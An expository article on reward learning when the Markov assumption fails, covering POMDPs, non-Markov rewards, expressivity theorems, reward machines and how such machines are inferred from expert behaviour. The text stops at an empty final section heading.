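# Reward Learning Without the Markov Assumption: Which Guarantees Hold

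## What is a Markov state, and where does reward learning assume one?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what an AI system should pursue from evidence about what people want. The evidence is usually demonstrations, where somebody performs the task, or comparisons, where somebody picks the better of two stretches of behaviour. An algorithm then fits a reward function to this evidence. The reward function assigns a number to each thing the system might do, and the system learns to act in ways that maximise the total.

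Engineers use reward learning because few goals are easy to write down as rewards. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives chess as an exception, where the goal is fully specified by a reward of 1 for every winning position, −1 for every losing one and 0 for the rest. Nobody has a similar list for "fix this bug" or "look after this patient".

Theorists have proved a good deal about when reward learning succeeds, such as which data suffice to determine a reward and how well an imitator can perform. Most of their theorems assume that the current state contains everything that matters. Real systems often observe much less. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of learning theory, gives the example of a dialogue agent, which receives the user's words but not the user's intent or satisfaction, and warns that the standard theory does not apply to such cases without modification.

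### States, histories and beliefs

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step $t$ the agent sees a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$, and the world moves to a next state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$. The agent collects a reward $R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ on the way. One complete episode, $\tau=(s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots)$, is a trajectory, and its return is

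$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

where the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. Its value $J(\pi)$ is the return it earns on average.

$P$ and $R$ are called Markov because neither depends on anything before step $t$. A Markov state describes the present fully enough that the past is irrelevant to predicting what follows. The arrangement of pieces on a chessboard is almost a Markov state, but whether a player may still castle depends on earlier moves, so chess programs store castling rights along with the pieces. This fix, adding to the state whatever part of the past still matters, comes up repeatedly.

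An MDP always has an optimal policy that is memoryless (it uses only the current state) and deterministic (it never randomises), so an agent that sees a Markov state can act optimally without remembering its history. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) starts from this result.

In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the world still has a Markov state, but the agent does not see it. It gets an observation $o_t$, which depends on the hidden state with probability $O(o_t\mid s_t)$. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) traces the MDP to Bellman in 1957 and the POMDP to Åström in 1965, so neither idea is new. What the agent has to go on is its history $h_t$, which holds everything it has observed and done so far in the episode. The history starts as $h_0=o_0$ and grows by one action and one observation at each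 step:

$$h_{t+1}=(h_t,\,a_t,\,o_{t+1}).$$

Some papers, such as *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), also include past rewards in the history. This matters only if a reward provides information that the observations do not. A history-dependent policy $\pi(a\mid h_t)$ may use the whole history, while a memoryless policy in a POMDP, $\pi(a\mid o_t)$, uses only the latest observation.

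The agent can also boil its history down to a belief, the probability $b_t(s)$ that the hidden state is $s$ given $h_t$. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule updates it:

$$b_{t+1}(s')\;\propto\; O(o_{t+1}\mid s')\sum_s P(s'\mid s,a_t)\,b_t(s).$$

The belief is itself a Markov state. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) explains that a POMDP is therefore equivalent to an MDP over beliefs, though one with infinitely many states. In principle, then, an agent can always keep the Markov property by using beliefs as states. In practice, it must know $P$ and $O$ to compute the belief, and planning is much harder. Solving an MDP for expected reward takes polynomial time, but no algorithm can find the optimal policy for every POMDP with no limit on episode length.

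### Three ways to learn from people

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for the reward that would explain a demonstrator's behaviour. A common model has the demonstrator choose each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its long-run value in the current state. Even unlimited data of this kind do not fully determine the reward. Adding $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$ to the reward at each step, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state, is called potential shaping. Over a trajectory, the discounted additions sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. The agent cannot change that state, so the same policies stay optimal. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the resulting identifiability theorem, which says that with known dynamics and a known discount, unlimited data on expert behaviour determine the reward exactly up to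 potential shaping. Because $\Phi$ is a function of the state, anyone who is wrong about what the state is will also be wrong about the size of the ambiguity.

Occupancy matching tries to do as well as the expert without settling on a reward at all. The occupancy measure of a policy counts how often it meets each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted:

$$d_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

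If the reward depends only on state and action, a policy's expected return is $J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)R(s,a)$, where $d_\pi$ is its occupancy measure. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected return under every such reward, including the unknown true one. So a learner can match the expert's return by adjusting its policy until their occupancy measures match.

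Preference learning works from comparisons. Its usual choice model is the Bradley–Terry model, also known as the logit model, in which the odds of preferring one trajectory grow exponentially with its advantage in return:

$$\Pr(\tau\succ\tau')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(G(\tau)-G(\tau'))}}.$$

In the version Van Roy describes, people judge partial trajectories, returns are undiscounted sums, and the reward function is typically a neural network fitted to maximize the likelihood of the recorded choices. This method is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has helped shape current AI products.

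### Four assumptions under one letter

The symbol $s$ appears in several places in all three methods, and each use makes its own assumption. To distinguish these assumptions, let $x_t$ be whatever the learner's dataset contains about step $t$, such as a web page, a line in a medical chart, or a camera frame.

1. Markov dynamics. The next record depends only on the present record and action: $\Pr(x_{t+1}\mid x_0,a_0,\dots,x_t,a_t)=\Pr(x_{t+1}\mid x_t,a_t)$.
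2. Markov reward. What people want from a trajectory is a discounted sum of terms $R(x_t,a_t,x_{t+1})$.
3. Memoryless demonstrator. The demonstrator's choice of $a_t$ depends on $x_t$ and on nothing else the demonstrator knows or remembers.
4. Informed evaluator. Whoever judges the behaviour sees $x_t$.

Papers tend to make these four assumptions together, in one line that begins "consider an MDP", but any one of them can fail while the other three hold.

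Suppose a website blocks visitors after ten requests in a minute, and the log records only the page on screen. The next page depends on how many requests the visitor made in the past minute, so the dynamics of the log are not Markov. The rest of the setup can still fit the Markov assumption, with a reward of one point per invoice opened, a demonstrator who chooses each click based only on the current page, and an evaluator who sees the same pages.

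A reward can be non-Markov even when the transitions and the demonstrator's policy are Markov. Suppose a courier robot's location is recorded at every step, and the robot earns 1 for reaching a patient's door only if it has already visited the pharmacy. The roads from the depot and the pharmacy meet at a junction, and from there on the location alone does not determine whether the delivery will earn the reward. The next location still depends only on the current one and the turn taken. A demonstrator who always drives from depot to pharmacy to junction to patient also needs no memory, because the route requires the same turn at each location every time.

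Suppose a doctor chooses between two equally effective drugs by asking which one the patient would rather take, and the chart omits the conversation. The doctor's choice then depends on something outside the recorded state, which violates the assumption about the demonstrator. The Markov dynamics still hold, because the charted recovery is the same with either drug. In clinical data, however, what a doctor noticed but did not write down is usually related to recovery too, so the Markov dynamics also fail. The standard assumption in this field is that the data include every factor influencing both treatment and outcome, or that the missing ones can safely be ignored. Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026), in *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, describe this assumption as strong and often violated.

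A dataset can contain a Markov state that the evaluator never sees. Suppose a coding agent's dataset contains the full project folder and every command at each step, but the person who compares two attempts reads only the closing messages. Van Roy raises a subtler problem. An agent has to build its state from observations, using some update rule $S_{t+1}=g(S_t,A_t,O_{t+1})$. A human judge may follow the same events with a different rule in mind and attach rewards to the states that rule produces. The learner then has to work out the judge's states as well as the judge's rewards.

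### Test, then submit

A small example shows how much a missing piece of state can matter. A software agent has finished changing some code and has two actions, "test" and "submit". Running the tests takes one step and leaves the screen unchanged. Submitting ends the episode and earns 1 if the agent has already run the tests and 0 otherwise. The discount is 0.9.

An agent with memory tests and then submits. The reward comes one step into the episode, so the return is $0.9\times 1=0.9$. No policy can do better, because no reward can arrive sooner.

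A memoryless agent faces the same screen every time and has to treat it the same way every time. If it always submits, it earns 0. If it always tests, it never submits, and again earns 0. Its only hope is to randomise. Let it submit with probability $p$ at each step, and write $V_U$ for its expected return while the code is untested and $V_T$ for its expected return afterwards. Then

$$V_T=p+0.9(1-p)V_T,\qquad V_U=0.9(1-p)V_T,$$

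and solving for the starting value gives

$$V_U=\frac{0.9\,p(1-p)}{0.1+0.9\,p}.$$

This is largest at $p=\sqrt{0.1}\,(1-\sqrt{0.1})/0.9\approx 0.24$, where it equals $(1-\sqrt{0.1})^2/0.9\approx 0.52$. Even the best memoryless agent therefore submits untested code in 24% of episodes. In the others, it needlessly reruns the tests about three times on average before submitting.

One bit, "tested" or "not tested", separates 0.9 from 0.52. This is a case of aliasing, meaning that the two situations call for different actions but look the same to the observer. There are two ways to describe the problem, and the choice is partly a matter of taste. One can say that the bit is a hidden state of the world and that the reward is Markov in it, or one can take the screen as the state and say that the reward depends on history. Under the second description, the dynamics of the record are still Markov,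 since the screen stays the same until the agent submits. The reward is not Markov, however, and the demonstrator is not memoryless, because a competent expert acts differently on the same screen depending on the bit. An evaluator who sees only screens cannot tell good work from bad. Adding the bit to the record, as a reward machine would, makes all four assumptions hold again.

The gap can be much wider than this. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994), Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan built a problem with two states that look identical, where the action that earns $R$ in one state loses $R$ in the other. With $R=1$ and a discount of 0.9, an agent that sees the state earns 10, while the best deterministic memoryless policy earns −8. Tossing a coin at every step earns 0 on average, and alternating the two actions, which takes no more memory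 than a clock, earns at least 8. These gaps grow in proportion to $R$, so merging just two states can reduce the return by any amount. They used the example to refute the hope, common at the time, that algorithms designed for MDPs would get worse only gradually as a problem became less Markov.

### When the observation takes the name of the state

Although much can depend on whether a state is Markov, people mostly don't check, largely because of vocabulary. Singh and colleagues noted that anyone can apply an MDP algorithm to a problem with hidden state by treating the sensor readings as states. The program runs whether or not those readings are Markov, and once the observation is called $s$, every theorem about $s$ appears to apply.

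Recent work on language-model agents, in which a large language model chooses clicks, commands or calls to other software, has many examples. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models such an agent as an MDP whose states are what the agent has access to, such as the contents of a web page or the output of a tool, and treats expert demonstrations as a list of state-action pairs. It also notes that a web form can appear to go through while the agent gets no sign of whether each entry was right. This is aliasing, because the agent can see the same page after right and wrong entries, yet the formal model counts that page as a state.

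Some MDPs of this type define the state more carefully. *EE-MCP* (2026) models computer use as an MDP whose state includes the history of actions as well as the current screenshot, which would be enough to solve the test-then-submit problem. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) makes the Markov assumption true by construction. Its state consists of the agent's position in the interface and the item details revealed to it. Its test websites send each action to a model that computes the next state and redraws the page from it, which few websites outside a laboratory do.

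Other papers start from a POMDP. In *AMBER* (2026) a web agent's policy reads the complete history of pages and actions, and Li and colleagues define agents in general that way. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, lists application memory, files, databases and network state among the things a screen may hide. A POMDP is the more accurate description, but papers that declare one often drop the hidden state a few lines later. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) declares a POMDP and then defines a policy that reads the goal and the current observation. It also writes the next observation as a function of the current observation and action, which applies the Markov assumption to observations. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *BiPACE*, likewise declare a POMDP and then let $s_t$ mean the observation,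 which in their words "plays the role of state". In *TimeWarp* (2026) the policy depends on the history in principle, but in practice the agent gets only the latest page and its own earlier responses, because several long web pages can overflow a model's context or confuse it.

Other papers use $s$ to mean the history itself. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) calls the current observation plus the interaction so far a "decision state". *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) starts with true environment states, such as database contents and user preferences, and reduces the POMDP to an MDP over beliefs. From then on it writes the policy as $\pi(a\mid s)$, reasoning that a language model's policy is a function of the conversation anyway. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) calls this the "context-as-state convention". It is much safer than treating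 one page as the state, although a transcript cannot contain what the agent never saw.

In this literature, the policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ may be conditioned on a true state, a single screen, or an entire conversation, and a theorem proved for the first case does not automatically hold for the other two.

Evidence that the difference matters in practice comes from training agents on a given reward, not from learning one. Several training methods judge an action by comparing the return that followed it with the average over other steps that share the same "current state". In *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, He, Feng and colleagues (2026) checked these comparisons against stricter ones, in which the steps also shared the same history, and found marked bias. The test example illustrates how such bias can arise. Suppose the agent submits at once in five episodes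 (return 0) and tests first in five others (return 0.9 from the first step, 1 from the second). If steps are grouped by true state, testing is 0.45 above average in the untested state, and submitting afterwards is exactly average, because the agent always submits in the tested state. If steps are grouped by screen, the average over all fifteen is about 0.63. Testing is then only 0.27 above average and submitting after a test is 0.37 above, so submitting gets more credit than the test that raised the return.

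In response, He and colleagues give more weight to comparisons between steps with longer shared histories. In figures that Wang and colleagues collected, a small model trained this way succeeded 92.8% of the time on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, compared with 86.7% for the method that groups steps by current state alone. Grouping steps by exact history does not fully solve the problem, because few steps share one. *BLPO* (2026) also reports that matching on observations mixes up different stages of a task, but it finds that the limited number of attempts per task cannot fill such detailed groups.

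Wang and colleagues argue, by contrast, that grouping by identical observation is too fine because it separates pages that differ only in wording. In their reproduction, 34.2% of groups early in training contained a single step, so the agent learned nothing from them at that level. They are surely right about the wording, but their general claim that matching observations is always stricter than necessary is true only if the observation is a Markov state. On the test-then-submit screen, the observation is not a Markov state, and matching it is not strict enough.

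In the theory of reward learning, the MDP assumption is at least explicit. Joar Skalse, who has proved many of the sharper results on what IRL can identify and how far a wrong model of the demonstrator can mislead it, wrote in 2025 that almost all of this work uses MDPs. Skalse named extending it to partially observable and multi-agent environments as an open problem, and cautioned that this is less trivial than it may look. Even a model general enough that nothing needs to be Markov leaves out some decision problems. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines such a model, in which the next observation and the reward may both depend on all past observations and actions. The model covers every POMDP, but some optimal policy in it never randomises, as long as the agent may use its history. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who never randomises will lose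 to anyone who notices the pattern. Skalse guesses that covering such problems requires an environment that responds to the probabilities with which an agent acts as well as to its actions. Meanwhile, work on narrower extensions has continued, including *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026).

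## What if the goal depends on what happened earlier?

An agent's goal can depend on the past even when the agent fully observes the present. The courier robot's reward at the patient's door, for example, depended on an earlier stop at the pharmacy. People have many goals like this, such as wanting a nurse to check for allergies before giving a drug, or an accountant to use one exchange rate throughout a report. Only the assumption of a Markov reward fails here. There may be no function $R(s,a,s')$ that represents such a goal, and if there isn't, more data won't help a learner that fits a function of this form.

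### Goals that no Markov reward can express

Suppose an agent indents two files, first A and then B, using either tabs or spaces in each. The state is the file it is working on. The user doesn't mind which style the agent picks as long as the two files match. Let $a_T$ and $a_S$ be the rewards for tabs and spaces in file A, and $b_T$ and $b_S$ the rewards in file B. The four possible returns are

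$$\underbrace{a_T+\gamma b_T,\quad a_S+\gamma b_S}_{\text{matching}}\qquad\qquad \underbrace{a_T+\gamma b_S,\quad a_S+\gamma b_T}_{\text{mixed}}.$$

The two matching returns add up to $a_T+a_S+\gamma(b_T+b_S)$, and so do the two mixed returns. If both matching returns were higher than both mixed returns, their sum would be higher too, which is impossible. So no Markov reward ranks consistent indentation above inconsistent indentation, whatever the discount.

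Giving a reward of 1 for each file with tabs makes the best policy consistent, but it also ranks spaces in both files last, below either mixture. If a formatting rule later forces spaces in file B, the agent will still put tabs in file A. Learning the reward from people's comparisons doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose people always prefer matching files to mixed ones, and a learner sees every such pair equally often. The Markov reward that best fits these choices under the Bradley–Terry model treats tabs and spaces alike, so even with unlimited data it gives each option in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred.

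*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies this kind of failure for three meanings of "task": a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, and a partial ordering of trajectories. For each meaning, the paper proves that some task in some environment has no Markov reward that expresses it. The two files illustrate all three, because each deterministic policy there produces exactly one trajectory. One of the paper's examples is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, no matter which.

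Whether a Markov reward can express a goal can depend on how strictly we read "acceptable". Suppose the user wants tabs in at least one file, which makes three of the four policies acceptable. If all three must be optimal, then $b_T=b_S$ and $a_T=a_S$, so the unacceptable policy is optimal too. If they only have to beat the unacceptable policy, a reward of 1 for each file with tabs works. No Markov reward can express the consistency goal under either reading.

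Not every inexpressible task is worth worrying about. Two policies may differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, and no reward can then rank one above the other. Still, Abel and colleagues found that the problem isn't limited to contrived cases. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting they tried, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets. The share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. (Random sets are hardly a sample of what people want, so the exact shares don't mean much.)

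They also gave a polynomial-time test for whether a Markov reward exists. A policy's return is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, with its occupancy measure as the weights. The requirement that one policy beat another is therefore a linear inequality in the rewards, and a linear program either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that there are none. The test is useful to a designer who knows the environment and can list the acceptable policies. A reward learner usually can't list them, because its task is to find out which policies are acceptable.

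### Trade-offs, risk and what could have happened

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that the problem disappears if a task is just one deterministic memoryless policy, because some Markov reward always makes that policy optimal. They prefer a stricter standard that requires the reward to rank all policies correctly. Training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward also has to distinguish better from worse among the imperfect policies it does find. They then examine three families of tasks.

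The first family has several objectives. Let $R_1,\dots,R_k$ be separate rewards, such as safety, speed and cost, with expected returns $J_1,\dots,J_k$, and suppose some rule ranks policies by these returns. Skalse and Abate prove that if any single Markov reward reproduces the ranking, then a weighted sum $\sum_i w_iR_i$ does. The proof relies on expected return being linear in the occupancy measure. Two policies that tie on every $J_i$ must also tie on that single reward. Because the occupancy measures fill out a solid region, it follows that the single reward's return can't change in any direction that leaves all the $J_i$ unchanged. By linear algebra, this return is then a weighted sum of the $J_i$, up to a constant.

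Except in degenerate cases, this result rules out strict priorities (such as safety first, with speed only as a tie-breaker), judging a policy by the objective it does worst on, and maximising one objective subject to a minimum on another. The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar result in 1955, that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are.

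Risk aversion is also difficult to express with a Markov reward. Suppose an agent can choose between a certain return of 5 and a coin toss between 11 and 0. The coin toss averages 5.5, so an agent that maximises average return takes it. A cautious person might instead maximise the average of a concave function of the return, such as its square root. The certain return then scores about 2.24 and the coin toss about 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discounts of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards order all conceivable trajectories in the same way, their returns differ only in scale and by a constant. Taking the square root keeps the order of the trajectories but changes the returns by more than scale and a constant, so no other Markov reward can have those square roots as its returns.

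They leave open whether this exact condition on the discount is needed, but some condition is. Suppose the discount is 0.1 and three actions are worth 0, 0.5 and 1. When two trajectories differ in reward, the one with the higher reward at the first step where they differ always has the higher return. This remains true if the middle reward becomes 0.6, so the two reward functions order all trajectories the same way, though neither return is a rescaled version of the other. Practitioners usually set the discount to 0.9 or more, so the gap has little practical importance.

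The last family, which Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, concerns what an agent could do. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start", which doesn't require the agent ever to go back. A designer who knows the building can list the rooms with no way out and penalise entering them, but the list will be different for another building. Skalse and Abate show that an ordinary reward can express any modal task in a given environment, but that no single reward expresses it in all environments unless the task doesn't actually depend on the dynamics. Even a reward learned perfectly in one building may therefore be wrong in another.

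### What adding memory repairs, and what it costs

The usual reply to such results is to put the missing memory into the state. For goals about the past, the reply is correct, and the construction is short. Let $F(h)$ score any history $h$ as one likes. At each step, pay the agent

$$r_t=\gamma^{-t}\big[F(h_{t+1})-F(h_t)\big].$$

The discount cancels the factor $\gamma^{-t}$ and the intermediate terms cancel one another, so the return over an episode is its final score minus its initial score. The reward depends only on the current history and the next one, so it is Markov if histories are the states. For the two files, $F$ is 1 once both match and 0 otherwise. For the cautious person, $F$ is the square root of the return so far. Skalse and Abate note that a Markov reward can express any transformation of the return if the environment is a tree, with only one path to each state. This is a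 special case of the same idea, because each state in a tree already identifies the history that led to it.

Memory doesn't fix every case, however. Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions, one that gives 1 on the first objective and 0 on the second, and another that gives the reverse. If we judge a policy by its worst expected return, a coin toss is best, because it averages 0.5 on each objective while either action alone scores 0 on one of them. But under any reward, the coin toss earns the average of what the two actions earn, so it can't be strictly better than both. Memory can't help here because nothing happens before the choice. Skalse and Abate explain the failure by saying that the best choice may depend on the rewards collected so far. This works if we judge each trajectory by its worst objective, but their definition compares expected returns, and under it the failure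 occurs because no reward can make randomising strictly better than every deterministic choice. Memory isn't enough for modal tasks either, because they require knowledge of the dynamics, which a record of the past doesn't contain.

Where memory does help, using the whole history makes learning difficult. A robot that chooses among four directions has about a trillion possible action sequences after 20 steps, so it will hardly ever meet the same history twice. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that it is reasonable to learn general history-based rewards. Most goals require much less memory. The agent that indents files has to remember only one style, and the agent that tests code only one bit.

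### How a reward machine works

A reward machine stores only the part of the past that affects the reward. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a finite automaton with a set of nodes $U$, a starting node $u_0$, and two functions. Given the current node and the latest events, $\delta_u$ gives the next node and $\delta_r$ gives the reward. A separate labelling function $L$ detects the events by turning each step of raw experience, such as a robot's coordinates before and after a move, into a label such as "entered the pharmacy".

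The machine for the test-then-submit task has two nodes, "untested" and "tested", and starts in "untested":

| Current node | Event | Next node | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| untested | run tests | tested | 0 |
| untested | submit | episode ends | 0 |
| tested | run tests | tested | 0 |
| tested | submit | episode ends | 1 |

To use the machine, one runs it alongside the environment and gives the agent both states. After action $a$ takes the environment from $s$ to $s'$, let $\ell=L(s,a,s')$ be the label. The combined process, known as the product MDP, has states $(s,u)$ and follows

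$$P'\big((s',u')\mid (s,u),a\big)=P(s'\mid s,a)\;\mathbf 1\big[u'=\delta_u(u,\ell)\big],\qquad R'=\delta_r(u,\ell),$$

where the indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't.

The product is Markov again. The environment's own dynamics are Markov, so $s$ and $a$ are enough to predict $s'$. These three determine the label, which together with the current node determines the next node and the reward, so no earlier history is needed. Theorems about MDPs therefore apply to the product, which has at most $|S|\times|U|$ states, where $|S|$ is the number of environment states and $|U|$ the number of nodes.

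In the testing task, a memoryless policy on the product can run the tests in the "untested" state and submit in the "tested" state, so it earns the full 0.9 that previously required memory.

The structure also speeds up learning. The label is the same at every node and the machine's rules are known, so the agent can work out from a single step what would have happened at each node. Q-learning for reward machines uses each step to update the estimates for all nodes, and it converges to an optimal policy when the agent sees the full state. Toro Icarte and colleagues warn that this method fails when some of the state is hidden, because a step that was possible at one node may be impossible at another.

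### Inferring the machine from an expert's behaviour

So far, we have assumed that a person writes the machine. Many methods, including that of Toro Icarte and colleagues, can learn one from data, but they often need to observe the rewards, which are not available in reward learning.

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, infer a machine from behaviour alone. They assume that the expert knows its node $u$ and acts optimally on the product MDP, with a bonus for randomness that makes the optimal policy unique. The observer knows the labelling function and sees the states, the actions and hence the labels, but neither the nodes nor the rewards. What the observer could learn from unlimited data is how the expert acts in each state after each sequence of labels $\sigma$. Shehab and colleagues call this the prefix tree policy:

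$$\pi_{\mathrm{PTP}}(a\mid s,\sigma)=\pi\big(a\mid s,\ \delta_u^*(u_0,\sigma)\big),$$

where $\delta_u^*(u_0,\sigma)$ is the node that the machine reaches from its start after reading $\sigma$.

The paper calls two machines "policy-equivalent" if they lead to the same prefix tree policy, and observing behaviour in that environment can never distinguish them. When the machines have a single node, this is the ordinary ambiguity of IRL, including potential shaping. With more nodes, the ambiguity also covers machines that differ in structure.

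Shehab and colleagues' main inference rule is that if an expert behaves differently in the same state after two label sequences, those sequences must lead to different nodes. They call such a pair a negative example. For example, a robot patrols four rooms in the order A, B, C, D. In one particular cell of room B, it heads for C if it has visited A and then B, but for D if it has visited A, B and C and then wandered back into B. Identical behaviour doesn't show that two sequences lead to the same node, since an expert may behave identically at two different nodes.

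The algorithm turns these pairs into a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem, which means finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical constraints. Each variable represents a possible arrow in the machine, such as "label C leads from node 2 to node 3". The constraints require that each node has exactly one arrow per label, and that the two sequences in each negative example end at different nodes. The solver starts with one node and adds more until a solution exists. An ordinary IRL step on the resulting product then finds the numerical rewards.

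Shehab and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one if the policies are known for label sequences up to length $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$, where $u_{\max}$ is an upper bound on the number of nodes. If the true machine and the learned one run side by side, each moment has an environment state, a true node and a learned node, so there are at most $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ combinations. A longer history must repeat a combination, and cutting out the loop between the repeats doesn't change where either machine ends up. So if a long history exposes an error in the learned machine, a short one does as well.

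In practice, far fewer steps can be enough. The patrol task has 16 cells and four nodes, so the bound is 256 steps, but six were enough. At that depth, the solver found exactly six machines, which were the six ways of renaming the three nodes other than the start. The true machine satisfies every correct constraint, so if the bound on the number of nodes is right and only renamings of one machine remain, that machine must be the true one.

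A block-stacking task shows that an expert's behaviour can fail to distinguish success from permanent failure. A robot arm should build one configuration and then another, after which it receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. If it passes through a forbidden configuration on the way, it receives 0.2 once and nothing after that. In both cases its later actions no longer affect its reward, so the expert moves blocks at random. The true machine has separate nodes for these two endings, but the algorithm found a smaller machine that merges them. The smaller machine explains the expert's policy equally well because a bonus on entering a node can replace the rewards that would come later (a form of potential shaping over nodes). It can reproduce the behaviour, but it doesn't show what counts as success, because success and permanent failure share a node. When Shehab and colleagues allowed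 four nodes at the same depth, more than 1,000 solutions fitted.

Real demonstrations are also finite, so the observer has to estimate action probabilities and may mistake chance differences for real ones. Shehab and colleagues therefore accept a negative example only if it passes a statistical test. Suppose there are four actions, and the expert turns left 75% of the time after one history and 25% after another, and otherwise turns right. By their formula, at their strictness of 0.001, the observer needs about 82 visits to the same state after each history for the difference to pass. The number of possible histories multiplies with every step, so visits to any particular one soon become scarce.

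In a simulated robot-arm task with a million trajectories, between 1.4% and 1.9% of the accepted negative examples were still wrong, and no machine satisfied all of them. So Shehab and colleagues switched to a variant that satisfies as many examples as possible. This left two machines, and the data weren't enough to choose between them. The same two remained when they used the true machine to remove the wrong examples by hand.

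Shehab and colleagues also applied the method to 200 recorded trajectories of thirsty mice in a maze, and found a two-node machine in which a mouse first seeks water and then explores or goes home. This fits what biologists had reported about the same mice. However, they had capped the machine at two nodes, so we can't tell from this result whether the mice keep track of anything more.

### Doing without event labels

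Requiring a labelling function is a strong assumption, because whoever supplies the label "entered room B" has already told the learner that rooms matter and where their boundaries are. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes this requirement. It adds variables for the label of each state, and the solver finds the labels and the machine together. The prefix tree policy becomes a history policy, $\pi_h(a\mid s,\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the raw sequence of states so far. The depth bound, $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$, still holds by the same loop-cutting argument.

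The drawback is the number of histories. On the patrol grid, nine steps produced 382,000 trajectories and about 414 million negative examples, which took up nearly 25 gigabytes. The solver received a random sample of them. Most of the negative examples are redundant, so Shehab and colleagues also developed an active method. It starts from short histories, collects candidate machines that fit them, and looks for pairs of longer histories that split the candidates roughly in half. If the expert's behaviour differs on such a pair, that rules out about half the candidates at once.

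The active method, starting from six steps and extending to 13, needed only 0.29 million negative examples, which took up 0.15 gigabytes. In 96.6% of 30 trials of its better configuration, the only remaining candidates were renamings of the true machine and its labels. Choosing pairs at random left 378 candidates on average. In a warehouse task with a pick-up point, a drop-off point and a danger zone, every trial of the better configuration had found the right machine by 12 steps, while random choice had made no real progress by 20. Total running time on the patrol task fell by about half, to roughly an hour.

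These are good results for 16-cell grids, but they depend on unusual access to the expert, because the learner can query the expert's exact action probabilities after any history. To estimate those probabilities from a human demonstrator, someone would have to lead the person through each chosen history many times. Shehab and colleagues call the work a foundation and not yet a complete practical solution.

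Both versions attach labels to states, which can also fail. In the test-then-submit task, the screen looks the same before and after the tests run, so if the screen is the state, no labelling of states can mark that the tests ran. Including the last command in the state fixes this, but it requires knowing that commands matter.

### Preferences generated by an automaton

Another approach takes the automaton as given and learns only the reward values. In *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025), a person first writes an automaton for the task, such as fetching a key, a sword and a shield before fighting a dragon. A program then compares pairs of trajectories. It ranks the one that completed more subgoals in the right order higher, and breaks ties by the distance to the next subgoal. A learner uses these comparisons to fit a reward $\hat r((s,q),a)$, where $q$ is the automaton's current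 node. The learned reward is thus Markov on the product from the start.

Alinejad and colleagues prove that the resulting policy comes within some $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return under the true, history-dependent objective, with high probability. They make four assumptions:

- Whenever the program prefers one trajectory to another, its true return is higher by at least a fixed margin.
- Some reward on the product can represent the true ordering of the relevant trajectories.
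- With enough comparisons, the learned return is within $\varepsilon_r$ of the true return on most sampled trajectories.
- The agent tries every action in every product state infinitely often.

Given a finite product MDP, the last assumption makes standard Q-learning converge to the best policy for the learned reward. Of the other assumptions, the third matters most, and comparisons alone can't justify it. In the earlier example, the outcomes were worth 0, 5 and 11. A learner told only that 11 beats 5 and 5 beats 0 might learn the values 0, 6 and 11, which agree with every comparison. It will then take the certain outcome over the coin toss, although the coin toss is better under the true objective. By Skalse and Abate's theorem, a complete ranking of all conceivable trajectories determines a Markov return up to scale and a constant, but a sample of pairs from one environment provides far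 less information.

The total error also includes a term $\varepsilon_t$ for errors on trajectories outside the well-fitted majority, and the theorem does not bound it. This gap matters because optimisation may lead the agent to exactly those trajectories. The theorem does establish that history-dependence adds no further obstacle once the right automaton is part of the state. Alinejad and colleagues report that their method often outperformed hand-assigned rewards on the same automata, in tasks ranging from small crafting games to a simulated warehouse robot, but whoever wrote those automata already knew what the task required and in what order.

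### How much memory is enough?

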